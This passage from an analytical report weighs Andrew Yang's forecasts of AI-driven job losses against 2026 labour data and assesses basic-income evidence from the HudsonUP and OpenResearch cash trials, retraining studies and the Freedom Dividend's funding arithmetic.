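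The same report's finding on entry-level work fits the AI explanation better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it barely changed. However, postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, partly because AI may encourage employers to advertise jobs they are less serious about filling.

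Layoff announcements are even less useful. JPMorgan tied only 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts of 2025 to AI, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang predicts AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs*. That is less than 5 percent, but it leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. Announcements can also exaggerate AI's role. The payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026 and attributed the cuts to productivity gains from AI. Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had accused some companies of "AI washing," or blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

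### The jobs Yang warned about

Yang's campaign illustrated its forecast with specific occupations, above all truck drivers. Yang 2020 counted 3.5 million of them and pointed out that automated trucks were already making deliveries in Colorado. The campaign added 12 million people who worked at truck stops, motels and similar businesses, though at other times Yang put the number who depended on truckers at about 7 million. We can't tell from either figure how many jobs self-driving trucks would eliminate, because motels and diners have other customers.

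McKinsey's researchers were also mainly concerned about clerical work. They expected American demand for office support staff, including secretaries and paralegals, to fall by 20 percent by 2030, according to Valley News. For call centers, a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, uses the ADP records to track customer service representatives by age.

| Occupation | Early warning | Position in 2026 |
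|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | Self-driving trucks would threaten 3.5 million jobs | Ramírez and colleagues expect transport and logistics to be among the main areas of decline over the next decade |
| Call-center workers | Software would replace thousands of helpdesk workers | Young customer service representatives have lost ground since late 2022, while employment of older ones has been stable or growing (SIEPR) |
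| Clerical workers and paralegals | Demand would fall by 20 percent by 2030 | White-collar employment of all kinds is down about 2 percent since April 2023 (Irwin and Brown) |
| Retail staff | Online shopping and automation would threaten an industry that employs one worker in ten | Ramírez and colleagues expect retail and sales to be among the main areas of decline over the next decade |

Of these occupations, call-center work comes closest to what Yang described, but even there the harm so far has fallen on the young, while his campaign worried more about the middle-aged. In the ADP sample, employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 percent, more than in any other age group. Retraining might well work better for a 23-year-old graduate who can't find a first job than for a 50-year-old trucker who has lost his job.

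In a 2026 podcast, South Park Commons' *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?*, Yang said he got the order of job losses wrong and should have warned management consultants, law school graduates and coders instead of truck drivers and call-center workers. He may be conceding too much. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70 percent of the decline over the next decade to come from jobs in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport, which are close to the jobs he originally listed.

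### Yang's new forecasts

Yang's recent forecasts are no more cautious than his earlier ones. Market Realist's *Andrew Yang makes a 'catastrophic' prediction* (2025) reported in December 2025 that he had told CNN that AI could replace about 40 million jobs. In February 2026 he said in an Instagram video that "millions of white-collar workers" would lose their jobs within 12 to 18 months. His list now included marketers, coders, designers, lawyers and accountants, as well as call-center workers. *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose* (Fore, 2026) also reported his view that the damage would spread to dry cleaners, restaurants and other local businesses as their customers lost income. On Substack, Yang wrote that up to half of all white-collar workers could lose their jobs, and argued that once some companies used AI to cut costs, their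 competitors would quickly have to follow.

The forecast losses are far larger than what has happened so far. Half of the white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass count would be 16 million, more than ten times the 1.5 million that the researchers call missing. A loss of 40 million would be more than the whole category, which has about 32 million jobs.

Much of Yang's evidence comes from people who build AI. He told CNBC in March that he had just come from an AI conference where people expected more change in the next six months than in the previous ten years. They may well understand the technology better than anyone without knowing how fast a bank or an insurance company will reorganize its staff. According to The American Bazaar, Yang also cited Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the automation of up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within several years, and added,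 "And I believe him." By June, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Amodei and Altman had both softened their predictions.

Yang saw early that automation would reach office workers, when he and his critics were arguing mostly about factories and trucks. He also has a good explanation for why layoffs have stayed low. "The easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet," he said in 2026, and both American studies found the hiring slowdown this implies.

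His claim that new jobs would come too slowly has less support so far. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations almost made up for the losses in exposed ones. Their total employment fell by only about 2 percent, though it grew in every older group. Some of these young workers have probably taken jobs that make little use of their education, which employment counts don't measure. But if AI were destroying work much faster than the economy created it, total employment across the whole sample would not have grown by 6 percent.

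The one-in-three forecast can't be judged yet, but a loss on that scale by 2030 would require a sudden break with everything in the data up to 2026. Yang's February forecast runs out sooner, between February and August 2027, but it will be hard to judge because employers lay off large numbers of people every year for many reasons. He could point to millions of lost white-collar jobs without showing that AI was responsible. A net fall in white-collar employment would be a clearer test. A drop of even two million in 18 months would be more than six times as fast as the decline since April 2023.

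## Cash trials and budget arithmetic: is a basic income the answer?

Even if automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, a government could retrain the people who lose work, top up their wages if they take worse jobs, or support them until they find new work. Yang dismissed retraining, expected cash payments to reduce work only slightly, and thought a modest new tax would raise much of the money. He has a reasonable case on the first two points, though he overstated both, and the budget is the weakest part of his plan.

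### The case against retraining

Yang's 37 percent figure for Trade Adjustment Assistance is real, but his campaign misdescribed it. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, found that 37 percent of the people whose training the program paid for got jobs in the field they trained for. The campaign applied this figure to all participants, only about half of whom received training.

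The figure is also a poor measure of whether the program helped. To measure that, D'Amico and Schochet compared participants with similar unemployed workers who weren't eligible. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants worked about as many weeks as the others or slightly more, and earned either about the same or $3,300 less, depending on the comparison. They had also given up earnings while they trained, so they earned less over the four years as a whole. But many of them finished their courses during a severe recession, and four years may be too short to see the full benefit.

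A longer study found better results for retraining. Federal investigators decide which groups of laid-off workers qualify for the program, and some approve far more than others. The economist Benjamin Hyman treated the assignment of investigators as nearly random. His paper *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* found that approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. More recent results are encouraging for office workers. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, found that training raised the earnings of people in highly exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work, which will be harder if AI spreads to those occupations too.

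Michigan's results depend on who is counted. According to the State of Michigan's *Granholm Says No Worker Left Behind to Continue* (2009), 72 percent of those who completed training got or kept a job. The other 28 percent were still looking, which is close to Yang's one-third. Bridge Michigan cites a 2009 state study in which 48 percent of the unemployed and underemployed people who completed training found jobs. Yang made a much bolder claim at the Iowa State Fair in 2019, saying that retraining in that state had a success rate of "zero to 15 percent." The Gazette's *Andrew Yang's claims about robots, retraining in Iowa appear off the mark* (2019) found no source for that figure and gave him a D.

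His better argument was that officials would struggle to decide who deserved help. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, shows how badly they did this in the program for workers displaced by trade. In its first six years, the program approved none of its 26 applications. Chinese imports later eliminated as many as two million jobs, but between 2004 and 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Congress let it lapse in 2022. Proving that AI had caused a particular layoff would probably be even harder.

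Leibenluft concludes that most help should go to all displaced workers, regardless of why they lost their jobs. That avoids the problem Yang identified without paying people who still have work. He also describes a promising alternative for older workers, whom Yang considered especially hard to retrain. The trade program's wage insurance paid workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. Their earnings rose by $18,000 over four years, and the scheme brought in more revenue than it cost.

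### HudsonUP

Humanity Forward helped pay for HudsonUP, a cash pilot in Hudson, New York, a city of about 6,000 people. The pilot gives residents $500 a month for five years. Only those with incomes at or below the area median qualify, so it tests a guaranteed income rather than a universal one. It began with 25 people in 2020 and added 50 in 2021 and 53 in 2022, for a total of 128. Humanity Forward pledged $500,000, two-thirds of the $750,000 cost of paying the first 25 people for five years. Hamilton, deCamara and Ford (2026), in *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot Final Report (2020-2025)*, name the Eutopia Foundation and Spark of Hudson as the funders and thank the Humanity Forward Foundation for its support.

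The first-year results in *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot* (Hamilton, 2021) showed employment rising from 29 percent to 63 percent in about six months. But the surveys were very small. Four of the 14 people who answered the first survey were employed, as were five of the eight who answered the second. The second survey also took place in July 2021, when businesses were recovering from the pandemic, and some participants told interviewers that this was why they had more work.

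Later results make the pandemic explanation more likely. Employment in the first group peaked at 85.7 percent in summer 2023 (six of the seven people who answered) and then settled in the mid-60s. In the second group, it rose from 46 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. In the third group, which joined in late 2022 after the worst of the pandemic, it fell from 85.7 percent to the mid-50s. If the payments had been raising employment, it should have risen in the third group too, but so few people answered that any of these changes could be chance.

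Only 55 of the 128 recipients agreed to take part in the research. Hamilton (2025), in *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot*, put the survey response in year four at about half, which seems to mean half of those 55. The 23 and 26 people who answered that year's two surveys were 18 and 20 percent of all recipients. The pilot also had no comparison group. Hamilton and her colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to credit the program with any change, yet they claim, without the data to show it, that participants did not significantly reduce their work, "debunking concerns that unconditional cash transfers discourage labor."

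The interviews are more useful. One participant, laid off by a hotel, said the money gave them time to find the right job, and a self-employed mother took six months off with her baby. But the payments did not make people financially secure. In summer 2025, more than 60 percent of respondents in each group still couldn't cover a $400 emergency, and rising rents were forcing some to move.

### The OpenResearch trial

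A randomized trial by the research organization OpenResearch provides much stronger evidence. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month, the same amount as the Freedom Dividend, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month as a comparison group. The payments lasted three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had an average household income of about $29,900. The final main survey was answered by 96 percent of them.

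In the September 2025 revision of the paper, the payments reduced the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800 (roughly 5 percent) less a year, not counting the payments. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents, leaving it about 71 cents better off.

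OpenResearch's *Key Findings* gives a smaller employment effect of about two points, close to the survey result. Employers' reports to state agencies show a fall of 6.6 points, but they miss some gig and contract work. The 3.9-point estimate combines the surveys with the employers' reports.

The trial contradicts the campaign's claim that only new mothers and students work fewer hours when they receive cash. Recipients without children reduced their earnings more than those with children, and although people in their 20s cut back most, extra study explains little of the overall decline. Most of the freed time went to leisure. But the campaign was right to dismiss the larger fear that people would stop working, because the great majority of recipients who would have worked without the cash still did.

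The evidence is weaker for some of the other promised benefits. Yang 2020 expected cash to move people into jobs that suited them better and to encourage new businesses. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in recipients' job quality and could rule out an average raise of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers detected no increase in the number who did. Recipients felt better about their lives in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

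### What the trials leave untested

Neither program was universal. A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties are too few to affect rents, prices or wages, but a payment to every adult might affect all three. Vivalt and colleagues name this as a question for further research. Donors also covered the cost, so nobody in the trial had to pay a new tax on their purchases. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, and some who kept their jobs might have left if the payment had been for life.

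The biggest difference between the trial and mass displacement is the state of the job market. Employment in the comparison group rose from 59 percent to 74 percent during the trial, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. During mass displacement, a 4-point fall in work would matter less, because someone else would probably want the job that a recipient gave up. But the payment would also have to cover much more of a person's income. By the third year, people in the comparison group had an average income of about $38,000, excluding the trial's payments. If a displaced worker had been earning that much, $12,000 would replace less than a third of it.

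### Paying for the Freedom Dividend

Paying $12,000 a year to 240 million adult citizens would have a gross cost of $2.88 trillion a year. *Andrew Yang's universal basic income proposal, explained* (Jacobson, 2019) uses a lower count of about 210 million, which gives $2.52 trillion. The campaign listed four ways to fund the payments.

| Source | Campaign's yearly estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing benefits that recipients would give up | $500–600 billion |
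| Savings on health care, prisons and homelessness services | $100–200 billion |
| VAT of 10 percent | $800 billion |
| Tax revenue from economic growth | $800–900 billion |
| Taxes on high earners, financial trades and carbon | The remainder |

The campaign counted the first two rows as one source. The rows with figures add up to between $2.2 trillion and $2.5 trillion. If the plan costs $2.88 trillion, the taxes in the last row would have to raise the other $380 billion to $680 billion. So the plan nearly balances on the campaign's own numbers, but several of them are too optimistic.

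The VAT estimate is plausible. A 10 percent tax would raise $800 billion from $8 trillion of taxable sales, about 42 percent of the $19 trillion economy the campaign assumed. That leaves room to exempt groceries and clothing, as Yang promised.

The savings on benefits are less certain. Someone with $15,000 a year in benefits would keep them and turn down the cash, which would save the government $12,000, not $15,000. The campaign counted "disability" in the spending it expected to save, but promised that people could keep Social Security disability insurance on top of the $1,000. It also expected savings on health care, but the OpenResearch team found no improvement in recipients' physical health over three years.

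The growth estimate is the most problematic. Yang 2020 bases it on a Roosevelt Institute projection that $12,000 a year for every adult would enlarge the economy by about $2.5 trillion by 2025. To raise $800 billion to $900 billion from that growth, the government would have to collect about a third of the additional output, but federal taxes normally take about a sixth. At that rate, the extra revenue would be around $420 billion, or a little over $500 billion with the VAT, and most of it would arrive years after the first checks.

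A tax-funded payment is also unlikely to produce so much growth. The campaign argued that cash gives people more to spend, and gave the example of a Missouri town of 5,000 adults that would receive an extra $60 million a year. That works if the government borrows the money. If it raises the money through taxes, other people have less to spend, and the boost comes only from moving money to people who spend a larger share of it. In answering fears of inflation, the campaign itself said that the plan "uses mostly money already in the economy," which is inconsistent with treating the payments as new money when predicting growth.

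Without the growth revenue, the gap is about $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year, or roughly half the cost. Steve Fazzari, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, was more favorable to Yang. He told Jacobson that the VAT and the savings on welfare would bring the net cost down to about 3.3 percent of the economy, which is still more than $600 billion a year.

The campaign assured voters that almost everyone would gain money overall. If shops pass on the whole VAT, a person who spends S dollars a year on taxed goods gains 12,000 − 0.10 × S dollars. Someone who spends $40,000 would pay $4,000 in VAT and keep $8,000. The gain reaches zero at $120,000 of taxed spending, far more than most people spend.

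That calculation leaves out existing benefits and the rest of the funding. Someone who trades $700 a month in benefits for the $1,000 gains only $3,600 a year and breaks even at $36,000 of taxed spending. Anyone who keeps their benefits instead gets no cash and still pays the VAT, so some of the poorest people would be worse off. If the growth revenue never came and the government doubled the VAT to replace it, the break-even point for someone with no benefits to give up would fall to $60,000.

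Paying only displaced workers would cost far less than the Freedom Dividend. If automation put 20 million people out of work, giving each of them $12,000 would cost $240 billion, a twelfth as much. Yang countered that targeted programs often fail to reach people. In his 2021 talk for Stanford HAI, he pointed to $46.5 billion of pandemic aid for renters, 89 percent of which was still undistributed eight months later. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports him, but these failures are a reason to simplify the rules and hardly justify spending twelve times as much.

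### Life without work

Edward Glaeser objected to a country living off a UBI because of the loss of work itself, so his objection would stand even if the money could be found. Fazzari had a similar worry, and suggested that a government job guarantee might fit better with the American idea of earning a decent living.

The campaign's reply to fears of idleness was that the payment is too small to live on comfortably. This doesn't answer Glaeser, who was considering the future Yang himself predicted, in which the jobs are gone and people can't work to get ahead. The campaign came closer to an answer when it predicted that cash would also support useful activities the market doesn't pay for, such as art and volunteering.

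The OpenResearch trial offers some evidence on how people use free time. One recipient, Nathan, halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son. Another, Shawn, had been working 72 hours a week and took a break, which he spent mostly playing a video game. Vivalt and colleagues think policymakers should respect such choices, because people gave up income to make them. But Nathan and Shawn chose to work less, and people who lose their jobs against their will may not feel the same way about having more free time.

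### Yang's proposals of 2026

Yang has since changed both the tax and the payment. In 2026 he said it was time to "stop taxing labor" and to tax AI instead. The Freedom Dividend would have left income and payroll taxes mostly in place and added a VAT, which applies to haircuts as well as software. A tax on AI would more directly target the companies that gain from automation. Cutting taxes on labor would also make workers cheaper relative to machines, so it might save some jobs, whereas the Freedom Dividend would only have compensated people for losing them. Leibenluft, too, wants to remove tax incentives to replace workers.

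Raising enough money is again the difficulty. Taxes on labor provide most of the federal government's revenue, so a tax on AI would have to replace the revenue from any labor taxes Yang cut before it could pay for a new benefit. It would also need a base that technology companies couldn't easily move or relabel. Yang supported a VAT partly because these companies are skilled at avoiding tax.

In August 2026, Yang proposed a payment of $15,000 for families. His earlier Freedom Dividend would have gone to each adult separately, so a couple would have received $24,000 a year whether or not they had children. The new proposal is closer to the family policy that Humanity Forward adopted after he left, though he still gives AI as the reason for it.
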